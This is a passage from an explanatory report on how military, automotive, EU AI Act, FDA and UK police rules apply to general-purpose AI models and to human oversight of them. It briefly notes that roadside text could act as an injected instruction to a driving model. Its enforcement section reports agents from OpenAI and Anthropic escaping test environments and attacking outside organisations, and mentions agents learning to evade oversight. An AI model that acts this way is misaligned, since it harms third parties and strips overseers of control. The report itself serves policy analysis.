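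Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The department then issued formal designations under two statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in a court brief, and the company challenged them in two courts.

The courts reached opposite results. On 27 August the California court held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, denied it due process and violated the first statute, though the court said the department may choose whichever supplier it likes. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second statute by two votes to one. The majority wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design"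 to block uses the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take it.

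Both courts ruled on the government's treatment of a supplier, and neither had to decide whether Claude is fit to run an autonomous weapon. But the difficulty of testing a general-purpose model is relevant throughout the case. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relied on unrebutted evidence that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. The department and its cloud providers also test each new model before deployment, and the court noted that the government hadn't explained in the record why those tests would miss a hidden bias.

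Such tests could be fairly reassuring for software that only classifies radar signals, but a general-purpose model might pass them and still refuse a rare request that nobody had tried. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that two of the appeals judges suggested at a hearing in May that AI's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust in Anthropic were sufficient grounds for the label. Unpredictability was also one of Anthropic's reasons for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the only difference was trust in the supplier.

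A supplier may know its model's weaknesses better than the customer, and Anthropic's limit was stricter than Directive 3000.09, which permits autonomous weapons after review. The case against relying on suppliers is also substantial. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical system. A senior defence official said Anthropic had proposed that the department call the company in real time to seek an exception to one of its limits, but the California court found no evidence that Anthropic sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage terms. Such a call during an attack would be poor oversight, because the person answering would know little about the battle.

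A contractual limit also lasts only as long as the contract. Hegseth said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, so the department could remove the limit by changing supplier. The two prohibitions seem not to have affected the list of ten targets even while they applied, because a person approved each strike.

### Vision-language models in cars

A vision-language model takes in pictures as well as text and can answer questions about them. These models appeal to carmakers because they could help with rare scenes, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Engineers have few recorded examples of such scenes, but the model's general training on pictures and text may have covered something similar.

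Researchers at Tsinghua University and the carmaker Li Auto presented one such system, DriveVLM, in 2024. Its model describes the scene, picks out the objects that matter and proposes a plan. Such models were slow, and a car at 130 km/h travels 18 metres in half a second. They were also weak at judging positions in space. The researchers therefore built a second version that combines the model with a conventional driving system, and ran it on a production car.

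EMMA, a research model that Waymo built on Google's Gemini and presented the same year, goes further by turning camera images directly into a planned path, written as text. Boulanin notes another use for generative models, forecasting what other vehicles and pedestrians will do.

Approval still depends on how the car drives. Regulation 157 requires the car to warn its driver and come to a stop in the same way whichever model it uses. Under the 2026 UN texts, the manufacturer has to argue that the feature is safe within its stated operational design domain (ODD). The underlying model's ability to do other tasks, such as writing a legal brief, doesn't matter because the car can't output the results. The model outputs a path, and simpler software can reject a path that leaves the road or passes too close to a cyclist. Relins and Birks hold that a product stays general-purpose if its model is,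 but the car can't output much of what a general-purpose model can produce.

Approval of the driving can leave several things unexamined:

- **Why the car drove well.** Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1, from 2025, writes out a reason for each manoeuvre. Its developers had to train it to keep the reason consistent with the path, so an assessor should not take such explanations as evidence without testing them.
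- **Text in the scene.** A model that can read might treat a handwritten placard at the roadside as an instruction. Ordinary lane-keeping software doesn't have this weakness, and a track test would reveal it only if the testers brought a placard.
- **Spoken requests.** If a passenger can say "follow that taxi", the open text box is back inside the car. The standard definition of the driving task leaves out the choice of destination, so an assessor might overlook requests that change how the car drives.
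- **A new base model.** A carmaker that buys its model from another company may not know what changed in the latest version, even if the car behaves the same in every test.

An assessor can ask about all four when reviewing the safety case. The 2026 texts make this easier than a fixed list of track tests would, but only if the assessor understands these models well enough to know what to ask.

### Where the boundary comes from

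| Where the model works | What it produces | What holds whichever model is used | What can change with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a car | A path | The ODD, the takeover warning, the stop | Which rare scenes it misreads |
| Inside a weapon | Targets and a plan of attack | Limits on time, area and number of attacks | What it treats as a target |
| Advising a military staff | Text | The commander's legal duties | What the commander gets to read |

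In each of these cases, the boundary comes from outside the model. The task supplies part of it, because testers can define good driving far more easily than a good list of targets. Most of the rest comes from the deployment, which determines what the model's output can trigger and what checks it must pass first. The same model could be tightly confined in a car and almost unconfined in an intelligence office.

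Driving rules apply to the behaviour of the whole vehicle, so a manufacturer cannot avoid them by changing a component. Weapons rules mostly apply to things that count as weapons, and an army can keep a general-purpose model outside them by leaving the final approval to a person. Mistakes are also harder to discover in war. A carmaker usually finds out about a collision and can study near misses, while an army may never learn that a target was wrong, especially if the site is in territory it doesn't control.

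DiNapoli's proposal to cover target development would remove the first difference. To benefit from the change, the department would also have to decide which questions analysts may ask the model, and then check a sample of the model's lists against the full set of reports.

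## The EU AI Act: intended purpose and human oversight

The EU AI Act applies to exam marking, credit scoring and hiring as well as to chat assistants, so lawmakers could not fix one task in advance as the driving regulators did. Instead, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, called the provider, states what the system is for, which the Act calls its intended purpose. If that purpose is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, the provider must meet the strictest duties in the law, including human oversight. In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties to December 2027 and, for AI in certain regulated products, to August 2028.

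### A written purpose in place of an ODD

Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider", including the context and conditions of use. Authorities can find it in the instructions, technical documentation, sales materials and the provider's public statements. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) says that the purpose helps determine whether a system is high-risk and whether a high-risk system meets the requirements.

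Suppose a company sells a recruitment agent that reads CVs, ranks applicants, interviews them briefly by chat, books meetings and sends rejections. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies an agent like this as high-risk because recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Once the provider has stated the intended purpose as "ranking applicants for warehouse jobs", testers know which mistakes to look for, and an employer can check whether its own applicants resemble those in the tests. An operational design domain (ODD) does much the same for a driving feature. Khlaaf's proposal to assess each intended use separately rests on the same idea.

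But a level 3 car must detect that it is leaving its ODD, and the recruitment agent has no way to detect that it is being used outside its intended purpose. If a manager uploads the files of 50 current employees and asks who should lose their jobs, the agent will probably rank them, because the request looks much like its normal work. Any legal consequences come later, if an authority finds out.

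Marketing can also change the intended purpose. If a salesperson tells a hospital that the agent is good at choosing nurses, that statement is evidence of the agent's intended purpose, even though the software hasn't changed. The provider then has duties for that use as well, but no new evidence that the agent can choose nurses. By contrast, a carmaker that wants to add snow to a feature's ODD has to argue in its safety case that the feature can handle snow.

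### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Paragraph 4, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, lists five things the system must enable an overseer to do. Suppose a logistics company has 600 applications for 20 warehouse jobs. Its AI recruitment agent is supposed to invite 40 applicants to interviews and reject the other 560, and one recruiter oversees it.

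The recruiter must be able to understand what the agent can and can't do, and to monitor it for anomalies. For a simple program that scores CVs, the provider could meet much of this requirement by supplying error rates and a list of known weaknesses. An agent is harder to monitor. If it starts to reject people who give short answers in the chat, each rejection may look reasonable, and the recruiter will notice the pattern only by comparing many of them.

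The system must also help the recruiter remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. This duty is weak as written, because a provider could arguably comply with a warning on the screen and a page in the training manual. Tesla's drivers also had warnings, and some still relied too much on Autopilot. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to test the recruiter with planted errors.

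A third requirement is that the overseer can interpret the output correctly, which is easier with a score than with prose. A recruiter can learn what 62 out of 100 means and how people with that score turned out. If the agent writes that an applicant "seems unlikely to stay", the recruiter can easily understand the sentence but still doesn't know what it is based on or what the agent left out.

The recruiter must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all. The recruiter can easily invite an applicant whom the agent ranked 412th, but a rejection is harder to reverse once the applicant has read it, because they may have accepted another job within days.

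The last duty is to provide a stop button "or a similar procedure" that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state". This is the closest the Act comes to the minimal risk condition in driving. UN Regulation 157 specifies how the car must stop, including its use of hazard lights, whereas Article 14 leaves each provider to define the safe state. Suppose the recruiter presses stop when the agent has rejected 240 people, invited 15 and not yet read the other 345 applications. The agent stops, but 240 people have already received rejections that the recruiter no longer trusts. To make this state safe, the provider would need to have built in a record of what each applicant was sent, and preferably a delay before any message goes out.

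### What the deployer must do

Article 14(4) requires the provider to make oversight possible. Article 26 requires the employer to follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The employer must also monitor the system according to the instructions, suspend its use if risks to health, safety or fundamental rights arise, and keep the logs the system generates automatically.

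Gardhouse and colleagues think this is too little because deployers are closest to what the system does. In their reading, the monitoring duty only requires deployers to observe the system passively and suspend its use, and the duty to follow instructions does not clearly extend to setting up complex oversight. A provider could therefore design good oversight measures that no deployer has to implement.

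That conclusion seems too strong where the instructions are precise. If they say the recruiter must open every application before the agent rejects it, an employer that skips this step is not following them. But a provider that wants to sell its agent has little reason to write such an instruction, because it would cancel much of what the employer saves by using the agent. An instruction to "exercise appropriate oversight" makes the agent easier to sell and is almost impossible to violate. Article 26 also has no equivalent of the sensors that check whether a driver is available, so a trained and authorised recruiter could approve all 560 rejections without opening a single application.

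Some deployers must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it. They have to describe the groups it may affect, the likely harms and what they will do if those harms occur. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is consulting until 15 January 2027 on a mandatory template for this assessment. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of certain credit and insurance systems. As Gardhouse and colleagues point out, it leaves out many private employers, so the logistics company would probably not have to do the assessment.

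### Can an agent comply?

Gardhouse and colleagues make the more basic objection that Article 14(4) assumes an overseer can follow the system's behaviour in real time and somebody can halt or reverse its actions. Both are hard with agents. An agent's provider often builds on another company's model, and Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act doesn't require that company to disclose enough detail for hands-on oversight. The provider must then explain limitations that it can only partly know.

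The best reply is that Article 14 need not require a person to follow every step, because the paragraph begins by requiring providers to enable the five things "as appropriate and proportionate". The provider of the recruitment agent could hold back all messages until the agent has finished and the recruiter has reviewed the results. The agent's intermediate steps would then matter less, and stopping it would be safe because no applicant would have received a message.

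The same phrase leaves open how much review is enough. If the recruiter needs three minutes per application, checking all 560 rejections takes 28 hours, while checking a random tenth takes less than three. Suppose 28 of the rejections are wrong. The recruiter would very probably find at least one in the sample of 56, but on average would find about three and miss 25. Sampling works well if finding one mistake leads the recruiter to check the rest. If the recruiter corrects only the mistakes in the sample, most of the 28 people still lose their chance of a job. An employer could call either practice proportionate. The American directive on autonomous weapons also uses the word "appropriate", which leaves similar room for interpretation.

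Europe's standards bodies are supposed to supply the details. The draft standard prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Nannini and colleagues argue that a standard on Article 14 has to deal with agents that take many steps on their own, because the oversight gap arises there. They infer this from the law, because the drafts were confidential when they wrote in April 2026. They could describe the scope of prEN 18229-1 but not quote its requirements. In the meantime, Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has written a guideline on applying Article 14.

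Nannini and colleagues are more confident than Gardhouse and colleagues that existing law can handle agents, and think that in principle it already addresses the risks agents pose. But they conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the requirements. Another problem they list is that training may teach an agent to evade oversight. The two papers therefore agree on much of the technical difficulty, but Gardhouse and colleagues treat it as a weakness of the law, while on Nannini and colleagues' reading some agents don't qualify for high-risk work.

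### A chat assistant with every purpose

The recruitment agent at least has a stated purpose. A general chat assistant can rank applicants, mark essays and assess a borrower even if its provider has never mentioned these tasks, all of which resemble examples of high-risk uses on the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 addresses this problem.

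Under that paragraph, a system's purpose includes high-risk uses if the provider presents it as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" and does not consistently limit it. This holds especially where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding these uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them. The European Commission wants providers to describe any limits clearly, concretely and consistently in all their materials.

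Three providers could sell exactly the same assistant with different results:

| What the provider publishes | Likely status under the draft | What happens if a user uploads CVs |
|---|---|---|
| "Helps with any task", with no exclusions | High-risk | The assistant ranks them |
| Terms that exclude hiring, and an advert in which a manager shortlists applicants | High-risk | The assistant ranks them |
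| Clear exclusions of all high-risk uses in every document, with no examples that contradict them | Probably not high-risk | The assistant ranks them, unless the provider has also built in a refusal |

The draft would stop the second provider from advertising a use while disclaiming responsibility for it. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that many providers advertise general-purpose systems for recruitment, legal research or public administration, and thinks the draft may set a high bar for exclusions.

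But the third provider meets the test with documents alone. Paragraph 12 concerns how providers describe and present their systems, and doesn't require them to detect forbidden requests. A carmaker, by contrast, can't enforce an ODD just by printing "not for use in snow" in every manual.

The first provider would probably also struggle to comply once its assistant counts as high-risk. Article 15 requires it to declare accuracy levels, but an assistant's accuracy at marking essays does not predict its accuracy at assessing borrowers. The Article 14 duties would apply to each high-risk use, with different overseers and safe states. Most providers will probably find it cheaper to write exclusions than to do this work. The exclusions will do some good if providers also train their assistants to refuse excluded uses, but otherwise the draft's main effect may be more careful advertising.

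The draft is firmer about two other ways a company might try to avoid high-risk status. Freshfields, another law firm, explains that splitting a system into parts doesn't work, because authorities assess parts with a combined purpose as a whole. Arthur Cox adds that this also applies to agents that coordinate linked actions. Putting a person in the process doesn't normally remove high-risk status either. The Act requires human involvement in high-risk systems, although that involvement may support an argument that the software only does preparatory work. So, unlike the weapons rules, the Act's strictest duties would still apply if a person approved every rejection.

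Providers make the initial classification themselves, and national market surveillance authorities supervise it. The guidelines won't be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They are also still a draft, so paragraph 12 may change. The consultation ran until 23 July, and the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy. The Commission had not published one by 6 December.

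Article 14 will not require human oversight for many agents, whatever the final wording. In Nannini and colleagues' classification, mainly transparency duties apply to a customer service agent that handles refunds, unless it feeds into credit or insurance decisions. Transparency duties also apply to coding agents. The office assistant that cancels supplier contracts could do a lot of damage, but that use is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The assistant might become high-risk only because its provider advertised it for all office work, including hiring.

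### When a customer changes the purpose

Suppose a staffing agency buys the assistant from the third provider, which excludes hiring everywhere, and writes instructions for its staff on ranking applicants with it. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's obligations. The agency would then have to test the assistant for recruitment, document it, and design the oversight measures in Article 14. A company also takes over these obligations if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one that stays high-risk.

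This makes the agency legally responsible, but the agency didn't train the model and may know little about how it fails. A 2026 amendment was meant to help by requiring the original provider to give the new one technical documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and allow targeted access for testing. But as Gardhouse and colleagues note, this duty doesn't apply if the original provider has "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use.

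The third provider has done that. Its exclusions keep its assistant out of the high-risk category and free the provider from having to help the agency. This is arguably fair, because a company that forbids a use shouldn't have to support customers who ignore the ban. But the agency then takes on all of the provider's duties with very little of its knowledge. The agency could oversee the assistant better if the provider had written weaker exclusions.

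It is also uncertain what counts as changing the purpose. Written instructions to all staff probably count. One recruiter who pastes 30 CVs into the assistant is a harder case, and the employer may not know about it. A staffing agency that reads only its own contract could easily become a provider without noticing. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

### Duties for the model itself

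Late in the negotiations, lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models, which the Act classifies by their capabilities rather than by their intended purpose. The most capable count as models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can designate others. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce risks that could spread widely, whatever their customers plan to do with the models.

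This fits a general-purpose model better than a list of uses does, but it loses the precision of the older oversight rules, because nobody can set a takeover time for a capability.

A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 sets out how providers can comply. They must examine at least four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- offensive hacking
- harmful manipulation
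- loss of control over the model

Providers must test the model with the tools it would use as an agent, and look for unexpected abilities as well as known ones. Outside evaluators take part. When judging whether a risk is acceptable, providers must leave a safety margin for mistakes in the assessment and for improvements in the model. If the risk is too high, they must add safeguards or withhold the model.

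The Code treats loss of control as a risk and lists a model's ability to evade human oversight among its sources. But Gardhouse and colleagues found that it contains few specific measures for people to oversee agents. It has no protocols for overseers and no model-level emergency stop, only a brief reference to making the model's reasoning transparent.

The GPAI Code of Practice uses the word "oversight" in another sense. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that providers must assign four responsibilities within the company: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough money, staff, information and computing power. These people supervise how the company manages risk, rather than watching an agent as it sends rejections. Their role is similar to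 that of auditors who examine a carmaker's safety management system.

The Code's focus on the company is understandable, because a model's provider can't name an overseer for every use its customers may invent. As a result, a board may oversee the developer's risks and a recruiter may oversee a hiring agent, but the office assistant has an overseer only if its user chooses to be one.

Sources also disagree about the legal value of following the Code. Gardhouse and colleagues write that providers who follow it are presumed to comply with the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, only harmonised standards provide this presumption, and the Commission has not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

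### Why the high-risk duties are late

Standards for high-risk systems are late too. In May 2023 the Commission requested them by April 2025. It then extended the deadline to August 2025, but the standards bodies missed both dates. By October 2026 they had published only one, on how providers should manage quality. The others, including the one on human oversight, were still in development.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the duties for listed uses such as hiring and credit to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, partly because the standards were missing. The Commission had proposed to make the start depend on whether standards and other support were ready, but lawmakers chose fixed dates (A&O Shearman, 2026). Companies can plan for a fixed date, but if prEN 18229-1 is delayed again,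 they may have to decide for themselves what "appropriate and proportionate" oversight is.

The duties will also not apply to some products at first. Under a transitional rule described in the draft guidelines, systems already on the market before a cut-off date need to comply only after significant design changes, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Providers of chat assistants replace the underlying model every few months, so whether existing assistants have to comply could depend heavily on whether authorities treat a new model as a significant change.

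### The first test of enforcement

The rules for general-purpose models are further along. They have applied since August 2025 and became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (Euronews, 2026). The Commission's AI Office can now demand information from providers and investigate them, and the Commission can impose fines. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff at the time, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

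The first cases came from agents that got out of control during tests in the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic's Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for more. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

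In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the cases as a test of whether the Act applies at all to models that escape from testing. Article 14 could not apply, even if it were already in force, because it concerns people who oversee high-risk systems in use, and these agents had no deployer or customer. The Commission has to rely instead on the duties to assess risks and keep models secure.

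Some lawyers doubt that even those duties apply, since the Act exempts research and both incidents happened in tests. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the people who described the planned cases to Bloomberg argue that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption is much easier to defend for experiments that stay in the laboratory than for an agent that breaks into another company. A court might still follow the Act's wording and find for the companies.

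Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or in January, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Campaign groups and researchers have urged it to check the companies' claims itself, because the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about their own models.

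These cases may show whether a small office can get the facts from two large companies, and how far the research exemption extends. They can't show whether Article 14 works, because no provider has had to give a recruiter a stop button under it, and no authority has assessed whether a system halts in a safe state or whether a provider defined its intended purpose too narrowly. Arguments for and against the high-risk duties rely on the wording of those duties, draft guidelines, and studies of drivers, judges and programmers who worked under other rules.

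Authorities could gather better evidence before the duties start. Each member state should have at least one regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial scheme for AI systems, in operation by 2 August 2027, four months before the rules on hiring apply. Authorities could use a sandbox to run a recruitment agent on old applications, plant some wrong rejections, and compare recruiters who review everything with recruiters who review a sample. They could also ask the recruiters to press stop halfway through and work out which applicants had already received an answer.

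## Medical, police and state rules applied to general-purpose models

The EU wrote one law for AI in almost every field. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) instead applies its long-standing medical device rules to products built on language models. British police forces follow professional guidance, and several American states have drafted their own bills. For each, this section describes what the rules regulate, what determines their scope, what a person must do, and what has happened so far.

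### Intended use in medicine

In US law, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for the agency's advisers, defines intended use as the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the product's labelling. The company's statements, the product's design and the way the company distributes it are all evidence of that intent.

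Under this test, a general-purpose model is usually not a device, because its developer has no specific medical use in mind. If another company builds a tumour detector on the model, the FDA regulates the detector. That company is responsible for the detector's safety, although it may know little about how the developer trained the model or when the developer will change it.

A language model can cross this boundary by making a mistake. For example, the FDA generally doesn't enforce device rules against an app that lets people enter a herb and a drug and shows them which interactions researchers have reported, because the risk is low. If a language model writes the answers, it might also recommend a different combination, which is treatment advice. A tool that summarises a consultation might add a diagnosis that the doctor never made. An error in ordinary software makes the output wrong,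 but these errors also give the product a function that its maker may need the FDA's permission to sell.

### Software that a doctor can check

In 2016 Congress excluded some software for health professionals from the definition of a device. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, explain how the FDA now interprets the four conditions:

- The software doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
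- It works with medical information, such as symptoms, some test results and clinical guidelines.
- It supports a professional's decision without replacing their judgement.
- Its maker intends the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, and not to rely mainly on the software.

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, while under the US rule, software that a doctor can review may not need FDA clearance. If Relins and Birks are right that a reviewer often has to redo a language model's analysis to find its errors, this exemption relies on doctors doing the work that the software was supposed to save them.

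The FDA partly accounts for this problem by considering how urgent a decision is when it judges whether software meets the last condition, independent review. It reasons that people rely more on a machine's suggestion when they have no time to consider anything else. Software that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can avoid device rules, but software that predicts a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours can't.

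The FDA's review condition depends on what the maker intends and doesn't require anyone to measure how many mistakes doctors actually find. The FDA also doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a doctor a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold. A product that reads symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values and names one diagnosis could qualify when the alternatives are highly improbable. The doctor can compare that diagnosis with the patient in the room, which is a better check than a detective has on a summary of a file they haven't read. But a general-purpose model can sound just as certain when the alternatives are quite probable.

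### How a chatbot can fall outside

The exemption covers only software for professionals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's existing policies apply to devices for patients. According to the 2024 briefing, those policies cover software that gives patients a diagnosis or treatment recommendation based on their own case. A chatbot that does this would seem to be a device, but its maker can say it intends the chatbot for something else.

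OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. Users upload their health records, and the company promises to help them understand test results and prepare for appointments. OpenAI says in its marketing that the product is not a diagnostic tool. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* argues that OpenAI plausibly wanted to keep the product outside the definition of a medical device, but that a maker's claims about intended use are not enough to do so.

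Suppose a woman uploads her blood results to a chatbot and asks what potassium does in the body. The answer is general information. She then asks whether she should stop taking her blood pressure tablets, and the chatbot says yes. That is a treatment recommendation for one patient, although the product and its label have not changed. The FDA could argue that a company that designs a product to read health records intends it to do more than give general information, but it would have to make that case despite the company's written statements. The EU's draft guidelines, by contrast, would classify a broadly advertised assistant as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes such uses.

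The gap between regulation and use is widest in mental health. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports that the FDA has authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, none of them for mental health. Yet therapy and companionship came first in a 2025 ranking of generative AI uses. Many people who use AI for these purposes are presumably using general chatbots that no medical regulator has assessed for them.

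### An insulin app that keeps the model away from the dose

The FDA has cleared at least one product that, according to its maker, uses language models to talk to patients. The product, UpDoc, helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin. In June 2026 the company announced that UpDoc was the first cleared medical software of this kind, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists a "Conversation Service" and a separate "Clinical Service", but does not contain the words "language model".

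A health professional first enters the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose targets and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient reports readings, meals and symptoms by voice or text. Steptoe explains that the language model handles the conversation, while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose.

This design limits what the model can get wrong, but the model can still cause harm. Suppose the doctor's rule adds two units if three morning readings average more than 130. A patient reports 118, 124 and 136, which average 126, so the dose should stay the same. If the conversation software records 136 as 163, the average becomes 135, and the algorithm correctly follows the rule and adds two units. The doctor's maximum dose still limits the damage, and an app can reduce the risk further by reading the number back to the patient.

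The FDA cleared UpDoc because it was substantially equivalent to an earlier insulin product, and the summary lists no clinical studies. The agency relied on software documentation and on studies of whether patients and professionals could use the app safely. It also approved six categories of future change, such as adding languages and new ways to enter data, provided the dosing logic stays deterministic. These categories do not include replacing the model behind the conversation.

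The clearance is therefore good evidence that a company can use a language model within the existing rules if something other than the model makes the medical decision. It provides little evidence about whether a language model could safely choose the dose. The professional makes their main judgement before the patient uses the app, much as a commander sets a drone's limits before launch.

### Examining software like a doctor

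In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on products that might give the model a larger role. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is not binding, and the comment period closed on 19 October. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the discussion paper identifies unclear intended-use boundaries as a risk.

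*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes two scales for rating risk. One ranks what the software does: it informs, directs a decision, acts under a professional's supervision, or acts alone. The other ranks how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The FDA would expect more evidence as either rating rises.

RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reports that part of the evidence would come from an approach inspired by how doctors qualify. A product would first undergo standard tests of clinical knowledge and safe behaviour. Its maker would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, for example through shadow deployment, in which the software works on real cases but nobody acts on its answers.

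The comparison with doctors is limited because models fail on different kinds of question from people, as Kelly and colleagues found. An examiner can assume that a doctor who solves hard cases will also manage most easy ones, but can't assume the same of a model, so the confirmation stage matters more than the examination. Lenz's more basic objection is that the paper doesn't explain how makers should write the design requirements from which testers derive a pass mark. This is simple for a dose calculator, but if a product answers in its own words, someone first has to decide which of many different answers are acceptable.

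The FDA would assess the finished product and leave responsibility with its maker. Model developers could voluntarily file information about their models for device makers to refer to, but Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that filing would not authorise a model for any medical use. The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz observes that the FDA has been reluctant to do this in the past. This approach works better for errors that show up quickly, such as a wrong appointment, than for a missed cancer that nobody discovers for a year.

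The FDA has no separate rules for agents, but it is asking whether they need additional evaluation and oversight, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The agency's risk scale treats autonomy as a reason for more scrutiny but doesn't cap it or restrict tools. In the EU, Nannini and colleagues found that the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents by early 2026. They advise providers to start by listing all of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. That list would be fairly short for UpDoc but would have no obvious limit for an office assistant with a browser.

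### Police guidance and the case for a pause

According to Relins and Birks, British police guidance on using AI relies mainly on two safeguards: expert evaluation before deployment and human review of outputs. They argue that both have lost their basis. To evaluate a system, an expert needs criteria for a good result, a way to measure it and earlier findings to draw on. Researchers have developed all three for facial recognition, but not for case summaries written by a language model.

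This claim is too strong for narrow requests. A police force that checked a sample of burglary summaries against the full files would have a criterion, a method and a first finding. It would be much harder to do this for every task officers invent, and again for every new version of the model.

Many frameworks apply the closest scrutiny only to high-stakes uses. Relins and Birks doubt that anyone can identify these in advance. For example, software that sorts incoming reports looks routine until it consistently ranks one type of crime last. They suggest treating all policing uses as high-stakes. That would end arguments about which uses qualify, but evaluators are scarce, so a force would still have to decide whether they should first review software used for child protection or for press releases.

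Relins and Birks want guidance to state which provisions apply to task-specific systems and which to general-purpose models. A police force that chooses a general-purpose model should record why no narrower tool would do. Forces would pause operational use until researchers had methods and findings for particular police tasks. An independent national body would decide when the evidence was sufficient, publish its reasoning, and suspend its approval if a new model version made the evidence outdated.

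There is also a substantial case for wider adoption, and Relins and Birks make much of it themselves. Officers spend a lot of their time on paperwork. A British government review estimated that fully digitising public services, with AI automation as a central part, could save more than £45 billion a year. The models could also find patterns or signs of danger to a child that nobody now has time to look for. In 2026 the Home Office announced PoliceAI, a national capability meant to speed up investigations.

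Supporters could add that a pause also harms people. If no officer would otherwise read a 400-page file, an incomplete summary may be better than nothing, as long as nobody mistakes it for a full reading. Relins and Birks respond to the pressure for speed by arguing that evaluation should come before adoption, because once a force has invested in a tool and its staff depend on it, it becomes very hard to act on a finding that the tool is unfit.

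A pause on operational use need not delay the research. Police forces could borrow shadow deployment from the FDA's paper and run a model on live cases while officers work without seeing its output. Researchers could then compare the officers' work with the model's output and count what each missed.

### State laws: regulate the use or the model?

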